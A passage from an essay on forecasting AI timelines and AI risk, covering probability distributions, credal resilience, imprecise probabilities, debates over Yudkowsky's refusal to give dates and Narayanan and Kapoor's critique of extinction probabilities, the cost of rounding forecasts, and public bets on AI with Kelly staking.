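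Curve fitting adds errors of its own. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, but it can match any two of them and usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that better curves barely changed the overall result, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what a particular person thinks. The respondents never saw their curves, and a forecaster should look at a fitted curve before publishing it.

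Adamczewski recommends summarizing a forecast briefly with two points from the distribution instead of a median year. By his analysis, the surveyed researchers gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance that it would be feasible by 2103. Ord gave similar advice to a commenter whose friends found "between 2030 and 2040" too vague to be useful. He suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

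### Does a probability need an interval of its own?

People who are unsure of a probability often want to put a range around it. One participant in an online discussion forecast a 0.00% to 0.02% chance of AGI by the end of 2034, with 95% confidence in the range. Another replied that this counts the same uncertainty twice, and the first later agreed that a probability should already include all of the forecaster's uncertainty.

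For a single yes-or-no event, that reply is right. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the chance of an event is 10% or 30%, and finds both equally believable. The probability of the event is then

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

The range has no effect on the bet. The break-even price of a one-dollar ticket is 20 cents, the same as for someone who has studied the matter for years and is sure of 20%.

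New results can change two forecasts by different amounts, even if both start at the same probability, because the full distributions behind them differ. Suppose a forecaster is assessing two AI agents that answer customer calls. Nobody has tried the first, and the forecaster considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The forecaster started with the same view of the second, which has since resolved 49 calls and failed on 49. Statisticians describe beliefs about an unknown success rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The probability that the next attempt succeeds is a / (a + b), and each success adds 1 to a while each failure adds 1 to b. The untried agent is Beta(1, 1) and the tested one is Beta(50, 50), so the forecaster gives both a 50% chance of resolving the next call.

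Then each agent resolves one call. The forecaster's probability rises to 2/3, or 67%, for the untried agent and to 51/101, or 50.5%, for the tested one. Before that call, the forecaster should have put the chance of ten successes in a row at 1/11, about 9%, for the untried agent and at about 0.15% for the tested one. The single probability was enough for betting on the next call, but not for betting on a longer series or deciding whether a trial was worth its price.

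This property is called resilience. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Credal resilience* describes a probability as more resilient the less its holder expects new evidence to change it. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about forecasting, wants people to report resilience alongside the probability. In his example, someone puts a 12% chance on the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year and adds that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by 6 percentage points. He also suggests giving a 95% interval for what the median superforecaster would say (superforecasters are people chosen for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). Such an interval adds information because it is a range for a different quantity, either someone else's estimate or the forecaster's own after more work.

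Lewis argues against rounding. People who distrust their own 12% often say "about 10%" or "unlikely" to avoid sounding too sure, but a planner who uses the rounded figure to calculate a budget starts with an error of one-sixth. He cites research in which sorting forecasts into seven broad bins made everyone less accurate, including mediocre forecasters, although the loss for typical forecasters was around 1%. A reader objected that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert on Sudan. That seems likely, and it is a good reason to say how easily the estimate would change whenever giving a precise figure.

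A forecaster who gives a probability of 12% can add that they expect to end up at 6% or 18% with equal chances, but can't say they expect to end up higher on average, because then their forecast should already be higher.

AGI is a harder case than phone calls, because it will arrive at most once and has no success rate to count. A forecaster can still look at how far their earlier forecasts have moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his group then brought its medians forward by about a year and a half in one quarter. Anyone making a ten-year plan around the January figure would have wanted to know it might move that far by April.

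### Imprecise probabilities

So far we have assumed that the forecaster has a single probability, however uncertain. Some philosophers and statisticians think that weak evidence may not support any single number, and that the honest response is an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 5% to 30%, without favoring any of them. One reader of Lewis's essay described the feeling behind this view, saying that several numbers often seem equally justified, or none does.

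The difference shows up in betting. Someone with an imprecise probability of 5% to 30% would buy a one-dollar ticket for less than 5 cents and sell one for more than 30 cents, but might refuse to do either at prices in between. The forecaster with the untried AI agent is very unsure of the success rate but still has a probability of 50% for the next call, and so would buy a ticket on it for 45 cents or sell one for 55.

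Imprecise probabilities are hard to score because the true probability of an event is never observed. We learn only whether the event happened, and both outcomes are compatible with "5% to 30%". A range for a headcount is easier to score, because the Bureau eventually publishes a number that is either inside the range or outside it.

It might seem that a clever enough formula could get round this, but it can't. Take a proper scoring rule for single probabilities that charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% costs 0.7² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. Now someone reports "20% to 40%", and the rule has to set a penalty for each outcome:

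- If the penalties are 0.55 and 0.12, the person would have done better by reporting 30%, whatever happened, so nobody should ever report the range.
- If they are 0.49 and 0.09, the range earns exactly the same as 30%, so there is no reason to report it.
- If they are 0.45 and 0.08, a person who really believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.191 for the range and 0.21 for the truth, so that person should pretend to be imprecise.

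Other penalties may require a comparison with a number other than 30%, but each has one of these three problems. No penalty of this kind can give both precise and imprecise forecasters a positive reason to report what they believe.

That is a strong practical objection for anyone who wants a track record, but it doesn't show that everybody has a precise probability for everything. A forecaster torn between 5% and 30% can submit one number for scoring and publish the range next to it, with a note on what evidence would narrow it.

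## Why some forecasters refuse to give numbers or intervals

Some people with strong views about AI are reluctant to publish numbers or ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has argued against naming the year it will arrive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who find such fears alarmist, think governments should not base policy on any published probability that AI will cause human extinction.

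### Predicting that something will happen, but not when

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with other forecasters. He thinks people can sometimes foresee an invention but can almost never foresee its date. Some people predicted aircraft and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years before each appeared, he writes, some people still thought it was fifty years away, while others had called it imminent decades too early. He is confident that AGI will come, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible and researchers keep making progress, but he expects at most about two years' warning. He was less cautious at nineteen, when he thought researchers might build AGI by 2005 if they tried hard and had "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on a T-shirt.

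Yudkowsky's main example of a failed date is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec used the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, then extended the trend in computer speeds to see when a machine would match it. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Supercomputers reached the required speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how fast computers are, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power they need to build AGI with that knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for computer speed. Yudkowsky compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of that law couldn't predict when the world would be destroyed without knowing today's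 minimum.

Moravec has become a poor example of what the subtitle of Yudkowsky's essay calls "The Trick That Never Works". In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expects supercomputers costing $10 million to be fast enough before 2010, and home computers costing $1,000 to catch up by 2030. Christiano took the forecast for AI itself to be a broad range between those dates. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Many forecasters in 2026 would call that a sensible guess, though Moravec may have been lucky. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, suggested that the method might do fairly well because Moravec's graph tracked the input that had changed most, since the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the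 number of people working on it by only a few.

Even if dates are as hard to predict as Yudkowsky thinks, that is a reason to give a wide distribution rather than none. He partly accepts this. When an imaginary critic asks whether he has a median, he replies that he has never tried to produce one, but that he must have some implicit distribution or else be acting incoherently. Later he admits that his behaviour suggests a median "well before 2050", which is already a probability forecast because it implies a chance well above 50% of AGI by 2050. He was more specific in a *Guardian* interview in February 2024, saying that the time humanity has left looked "more like five years than 50 years" and could be two years or ten. He attached no probability to that range, so nobody can score it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, predicts the catastrophe without giving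 a date.

### Gut feelings and made-up numbers

Yudkowsky also fears that any probability he put into words would be "stupider" than the intuition behind it. He defended this idea in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008) with the example of a baseball player, who does not assign a probability to every spot where the ball might land and would probably play worse by trying. The laws of probability still apply to the player, who may accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but catching the ball matters more than being consistent. Holden Karnofsky likewise notes in *The Bayesian Mindset* that the theorems about consistent choice require people to act as if they had probabilities, not to write them down.

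Yudkowsky took his example of a bad number from a conference on global catastrophes. A speaker there put the chance that physicists were wrong about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would then destroy the world at 1 in 1,000 or more, for a combined chance of at least 1 in a million. Yudkowsky objected that the speaker had no basis for either number and that they made a weak argument seem authoritative. He added that new research could not lower them, because any new paper might also be wrong. He advised that "numbers should come from numbers", and preferred to debate a general rule against physics experiments whose safety nobody can prove.

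He would be much more alarmed by a device with a known 1-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than he was by the collider. But he admitted that he could not make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He chose to live with this inconsistency until he could see how to make his beliefs more accurate.

Hanson disagreed with *When Not to Use Probabilities* in the comments on its LessWrong copy. He wrote that most reasoning about society does not start from numbers, so people should pick a number and revise it as soon as it conflicts with their other numbers. He thought the real danger was anchoring, or staying too close to the first number. Another commenter pointed out that people are bad at multiplying in their heads, so it is better to guess two probabilities and multiply them than to guess the product directly.

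The collider example supports Hanson, because Yudkowsky would probably not have noticed his inconsistency without trying out numbers. Elsewhere in the essay, he also gave a 75% probability that the speaker's side would have made the same argument whatever physicists had published. One reader thought this number was a joke but said it was still useful, because otherwise they would have assumed Yudkowsky was more certain.

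Catching a ball is a poor comparison for forecasting AGI, because a baseball player has caught thousands of balls and learned from each miss within seconds, while nobody has had any practice at predicting when AGI will arrive. There is little reason to expect an untrained intuition to be better than the number someone makes from it. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he warns against putting guesses through a calculation and trusting the answer more than the guesses.

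### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's refusal annoyed more people because he also mocked forecasters who do give numbers. In April 2022, after Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer, he wrote on Twitter that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He mocked them again in May, when the forecast jumped after DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could both chat and play games.

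This prompted Jotto999 to write *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Yudkowsky's debates and tweets did not meet its four requirements for a track record, described earlier. Jotto999 also answered his reasons for withholding numbers, arguing that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, that someone who never tests an intuition can't know whether it is any good, and that experts in a subject usually have only a small advantage at forecasting it. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders had said that performance on short-term questions is no evidence of skill at long-term ones. Jotto999 replied that a forecaster who has shown good calibration on three-year questions is still more likely to forecast well on thirty-year questions than someone who hasn't shown any.

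Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky in the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky claimed to reason better than the Metaculus forecasters, not to have a better record. Kokotajlo made the same claim about his own AGI forecasts but agreed that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them. He also thought Metaculus should have changed its forecast before Gato came out, because Gato combined components that researchers had already published. Jotto999 accepted the correction and changed "claimed" to "implied".

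One of the forecasters, David Johnston, had a good reason for changing his forecast so late. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system, even after it became possible. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. So part of what Yudkowsky took for slow thinking about AI was uncertainty about whether anyone would build a system that met the question's terms.

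Yudkowsky then joined the discussion. In an April tweet, he had wondered what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years, which he said implied that the forecast would move again. It moved within a month, and he counted this as "a successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre answered that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most likely everyone would have forgotten the tweet. A commenter called artifex added that most Metaculus forecasters would have made the same prediction. Artifex later supported this by reporting that the median date on the site's general AI question had gone from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, then back to 2038. Predicting a five-year drop at some point in three years is not impressive when the median moves that much in both directions.

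Yudkowsky's essay contains another guess that nobody can score. He suspected that scaling up the exact GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at a system that "behaves like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not exist yet, so the comparison had no fixed meaning. He could also exclude any later model by saying its design had changed.

Yudkowsky has a stronger case on his 2008 debate with Hanson about how AI would develop. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall. Hanson had expected AI to take centuries and to come from specialised engineering, but general methods turned out to work. The debate was also about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, and Christiano thought that looked even less likely now that AI projects cost billions. Oliver Habryka replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released GPT-2. Ten months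 later another commenter counted about 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against him. Old debates can provide evidence in this way only if both sides are honest about what they expected.

Jotto999 is right on the main point. Yudkowsky may well understand AI better than the people he mocks, but readers can't check this, and he could have made it checkable by spending a few minutes entering a distribution on Metaculus. Someone who refuses to forecast may still know something, though. Elizabeth van Nostrand, whose remarks another commenter passed on, gave the example of someone who rightly believes that a stock is overpriced but has no idea when it will fall. That person can't profit from the knowledge or prove it in advance.

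### Extinction probabilities as a guide to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, they accept that companies and researchers can forecast whatever they like, but they hold governments to a higher standard. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that does not rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject. A probability alone does not provide one. If two professors announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

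One kind of evidence for a forecast is a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, can look up accidents among drivers in the same city. Forecasters always have some choice about which cases to include, and *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) mentions the view that every event is unique in some way. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this is a matter of degree. But they estimate that a different choice of drivers might change the insurer's answer by 20%, whereas the cases people have proposed for AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

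A well-tested theory can stand in for past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, people have had to assume how much computing the brain does and that AGI will need about as much. Even if both assumptions were correct, they would provide no evidence about loss of control.

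What remains is the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ enormously. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly stories about what AI might do, such as cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

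### Can a track record show who overestimates small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't show which of these forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. By their calculation, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic rule, a common proper scoring rule. They call this sort of exaggeration of small probabilities "simply empirically undetectable".

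That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck plays a huge part. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions have a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Large exaggerations can be detected with even fewer. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%.

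Better arithmetic isn't enough to validate the extinction forecasts, though. To build a track record, someone would have to find hundreds of unrelated questions that test the same skill as predicting human extinction, then wait for the answers. Nobody knows what those questions would be, so the missing reference class also makes a track record hard to get.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and because the logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes anyone who says 0% and is wrong, which they think pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. The selection effect is plausible, but the scoring argument is weaker. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their average estimate, not the top of their range. Someone who thinks there is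 a 90% chance that a risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 5% should report about 0.5%. That is far above the figure they think most likely, but it is also the probability at which they would expect to break even on a bet.

Another objection, from a reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that the risk from AI has no clear baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of a strike if nobody tries to stop it. AI has no equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway as part of making a good product. A 5% chance of extinction could therefore mean 5% with today's precautions or 5% after everything people will do in response to the danger. This is a good objection to most published figures, but forecasters can meet it by stating which precautions they assume.

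### What a government should do without a reliable number

Another reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor were confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, even though they thought nobody could estimate that risk. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defended using such forecasts in policy. Hickman argued that probabilities make it possible to hold forecasters accountable and work well alongside scenario planning.

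A wide spread of estimates can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and remove the risk of a $2 trillion loss. Its break-even probability is 0.05%, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3% would both justify it. If the rule cost $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 1%, and only the experts' median would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning matters most when the loss is extinction. Some people consider that loss so great that any probability above zero would justify almost any measure, and then the calculation depends entirely on a number that nobody can check.

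Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record, but they want the milestones to matter. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they again rejected risk probabilities as a basis for policy and recommended making society more resilient.

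### Radical uncertainty

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue more broadly that many important decisions involve futures that nobody can fully list, let alone assign probabilities to. They think that putting numbers on these futures gives false comfort, and that decision makers should instead work out what is going on and choose plans that hold up in many different futures. John Maynard Keynes had already written in 1937 that for some matters there is no basis for calculating a probability, and that "we simply do not know".

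This is a strong objection to a table that gives a percentage for every possible future of AI. It is less of a problem for a well-written question, which has only two outcomes, however many unforeseen events might lead to them. Nobody in 2015 could have described all the ways customer service jobs might change, but a forecaster could still have given a probability that fewer than 2 million people would hold such jobs in 2028. That probability would have been of limited use to a trade union, which also needs to know *how* the jobs will change.

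### Alexander's defence of probabilities for one-off events

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and deny that a probability means anything for an event that happens only once. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (March 2024) argues that everyone already accepts an expert calling a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". The same phrase also fits a landing on Pluto and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, and a listener may want to know how their likelihoods differ. Percentages provide about a hundred such phrases, in an order that everyone understands.

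He adds that a probability doesn't always show how much evidence is behind it, as with the tried and untried AI agents that both got 50% earlier, but anyone who wants to know can ask. A probability also doesn't replace an argument. Someone who cites the 20% chance that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives to a global catastrophe is reporting his conclusion, and his reasons are in his articles and interviews.

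Alexander's best argument is about Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Their forecasts are well calibrated, and an oil trader who relies on their numbers will do better over the years than one who rounds them or invents different ones. If a number behaves in every way like the chance of an event, Alexander sees no reason to call it anything else.

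Alexander is less convincing about complete ignorance. He says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it 50%, a claim that the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks. The claim does lead to trouble, because such a person would have to give 50% to AI destroying the world by 2050 and also 50% to its doing so by 2100, which leaves no chance for the years in between. But Alexander's main point still holds, because nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more worrying than a trivial invention.

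Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander, since they object to the evidence behind extinction forecasts and not to making such forecasts in principle. His example of the forecasting group Samotsvety supports their argument. People trust the group's 17% because they can check its earlier forecasts on similar questions, but nobody can check earlier forecasts on questions similar to extinction. Alexander shows that his 20% for extinction by 2100 has a clear meaning, but not that anyone else should rely on it.

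### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding probabilities made forecasts less accurate, so the extra precision carried information. The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015, answering 380 questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Gregory Lewis's argument against rounding, described earlier, rests on this kind of result.

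The Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 is a case where vague words did damage. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had privately given the plan about a 30% chance of success, but their report to President Kennedy said "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

For the test, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, which correspond to low, medium and high confidence, an 80% forecast became 83.3%. They then measured how much the average squared error grew:

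| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' figures are so large partly because their errors were already tiny and a few questions pull the averages up. On the median question, rounding their forecasts into seven bins increased their error by 10.2%. People could also learn to be more precise. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training could make finer distinctions than the others, while education and numeracy made no clear difference after controlling for overall accuracy. The training result supports Jotto999's answer to Yudkowsky that stated probabilities improve with practice.

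Much of this may not carry over to long-range forecasts about AI. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision helped across the time spans in the data, but Friedman and colleagues warn that they can't say whether it helps in forecasts that look several years ahead. The results for small probabilities are also mixed. When typical forecasters gave an event less than about 14%, rounding their forecasts to seven bins made them slightly more accurate on the median question, although superforecasters still became much less accurate. Most of the tournament's estimates of extinction risk are below about 14%.

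Every participant also had to give a number, so the study compared precise numbers only with rounded ones. It can't show whether Yudkowsky would decide better with a stated probability than with intuition alone. The study is good evidence for using exact percentages on AI questions that will be settled within months, such as whether a company will release a model by June. Exact percentages could plausibly also help in forecasting the number of customer service representatives in 2028, but this is untested, and the study offers almost no support for using them to forecast extinction.

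### What publishing a forecast can cost

One reason a forecaster may keep a probability private is that readers may give it too much weight. Yudkowsky thinks caveats make this worse, because a long report full of alternative calculations looks more authoritative than a bare guess. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into exact numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

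Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested worries about false precision on national security professionals. Decision makers who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more eager to gather more information. But when people made their own estimates, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the weaker forecasters. So false precision seems to be a greater danger for the people who produce the numbers than for those who read them.

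Readers may also treat a median as a deadline. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that readers could adjust the assumptions of a detailed timeline model, but that most people look only at its median. The newspapers that confused Kokotajlo's most likely year with his median made a similar mistake. Adamczewski advises giving two points from the distribution instead of one year, which reduces this risk and takes almost no extra effort.

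Reputation is a more personal worry. A commenter on Jotto999's post argued that someone who warns about AI gains nothing by naming a date. If the date is right, everyone is dead, and if it is wrong, opponents will call the forecaster a kook and nobody will listen when AGI arrives five years later. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was already famous for predicting doom, so vagueness did little to protect him. Christiano, who has made a public bet with Yudkowsky, admitted that it is easier to throw a mistake in someone's face than to gloat over a win, and that both of them might end up worse off. These risks are real, but they fall mainly on people who make one dramatic forecast, because someone who publishes many can point to the others when one is wrong.

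Yudkowsky says that thinking about AGI dates is bad for his mental health and fears that others would cope even less well. Jotto999 found this hard to accept from someone who had been telling readers for years that they were doomed, and adding a date does seem unlikely to be what would upset them. A better reason for caution is that a forecast can change its own outcome. If an alarming date persuades more people to work on safety, the disaster may become less likely and the forecast will look wrong. One commenter thought that looking wrong would matter little if people survived.

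A forecaster who is worried about influencing people can give a dated copy of the forecast to someone trustworthy and publish it after the outcome is known. This would not warn or help anyone in the meantime, but it would show whether the forecaster's private judgement was as good as they believed, provided they hand over and later publish every forecast.

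## Setting the odds and stakes of a bet

When two people give different probabilities to the same event, there is always a range of odds at which both expect to gain. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) announced one such bet. If the AI market crashed by the end of 2026, Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, would pay Remmelt $25,000. Otherwise, Remmelt would pay Abramovitch $5,000. Remmelt thought he had roughly a 25% chance of winning, and Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, so both expected to gain.

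### The range of acceptable prices

The bet works like a ticket that is worth the whole pot of $30,000 if there is a crash. Remmelt buys it from Abramovitch for $5,000, so the price is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7% of the pot. Write S for the pot, q for the price, a for the buyer's probability and b for the seller's:

buyer's expected gain = (a − q) × S

seller's expected gain = (q − b) × S

Both expected gains are positive when the price q is between b and a, here 4% and 25%. They always add up to (a − b) × S, or $6,300, so the price only determines each man's share. The bet creates no money, so both men can expect a profit only because each uses his own probability, and at least one of them is wrong.

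The halfway price, (25% + 4%) / 2 = 14.5%, splits the expected gain equally. Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Remmelt's odds are 1 to 3 and Abramovitch's are 1 to 24, so the mean is √(1/3 × 1/24), or about 1 to 8.5, which gives a price of 10.5%. This rule makes more sense when one probability is tiny. If one person says 10% and the other says 0.1%, the halfway price is about 5% and the geometric mean gives about 1%. If the sceptic says 0.01% instead, the halfway price hardly moves, while the price from the geometric mean falls noticeably.

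Bettors could also choose the price at which both expect the same return on their stakes. That price is a / (1 + a − b), or 20.7% here, and each man would expect to earn 21%.

| Price | Remmelt risks | Abramovitch risks | Remmelt expects | Abramovitch expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% (geometric mean of odds) | $3,160 | $26,840 | $4,340 | $1,960 |
| 14.5% (equal gains) | $4,350 | $25,650 | $3,150 | $3,150 |
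| 16.7% (the actual bet) | $5,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $3,800 |
| 20.7% (equal returns) | $6,200 | $23,800 | $1,300 | $5,000 |

The halfway price is a sensible default, but all three rules reward people for misstating their beliefs. If Remmelt had claimed to believe 15%, the halfway price would have dropped to 9.5%, and his expected gain, based on his actual belief, would have risen to $4,650. In practice people haggle, and Remmelt had started with a public offer at 1 to 7, a price of 12.5%, in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*.

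### What counted as a crash

Remmelt needed at least two of these three things to happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

A reader pointed out that these criteria did not fit Remmelt's forecast. Remmelt thought that investors would probably pull out while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions, so he could lose the bet even if he was right about the crash. He explained in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that he had first suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch had wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or the wider stock market could drive. Remmelt accepted revenue criteria partly because he was asking for long odds. A bettor can accept criteria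 that are harder to meet in exchange for better odds, so the 16.7% doesn't measure how likely either man thought an AI crash was in general.

Remmelt later lowered his estimated chance of winning to about one in eight, which turned his expected gain of $2,500 into an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet.

In early 2026, a reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times the threshold, and about $3.3 billion more in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its threshold for both years, and a bad quarter at Nvidia would not be enough by itself for him to win. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked Remmelt for payment. It is not clear from the discussion whether Remmelt paid. AI shares fell in the autumn, but the bet's criteria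 did not include share prices.

### How much to stake

A good price does not tell a bettor how much money to risk. The usual starting point is a formula that John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose someone stakes a fraction f of their money on tickets at price q. If they win, their money grows by a factor of 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and if they lose, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − f. Kelly chose the f that maximises the expected logarithm of the bettor's money:

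p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

where p is the bettor's probability of winning. Over a long series of bets, this makes the money grow fastest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

For Remmelt, with p = 25% and q = 16.7%, the formula gives a stake of 10% of his money, so $5,000 was the right stake for someone with $50,000 to bet with. Abramovitch was in effect buying tickets on "no crash" at 83.3% when he thought the probability was 96%, so the formula gives a stake of 76% of his money.

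That advice is alarming, and it depends heavily on the 4%. If Abramovitch had given a crash 15% instead, the formula would have produced a stake of only 10%. People are rarely sure enough of their probabilities to risk most of their savings on them, and an opponent's willingness to bet is some evidence that those probabilities are wrong. Betting too little also reduces expected growth less than betting too much. At Remmelt's probability, half the Kelly stake keeps more than three-quarters of the expected growth, while double the Kelly stake keeps only about a quarter. Many gamblers who use the formula therefore stake half the amount it gives, or less.

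Most people who bet on AI stake less still, because they make only a few such bets and need their money for other things. Remmelt said he did not have a high income. Abramovitch would have bet more, and he argued that larger amounts make people at least a little more serious. A reader replied that seriousness depends on the size of the bet relative to the person's income. In the same discussion, someone offered to pay $10,000 if US unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027, in exchange for $5,000 if it didn't. Another commenter accepted those odds but cut the amounts to $2,000 and $1,000, which kept the break-even probability at one-third.

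### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who disputed Scott Alexander's victory over image generators, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even when

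2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

which makes p equal to 10/11, or about 91%.

They divided the tasks by the ability each would require of a person:

- Four are for ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
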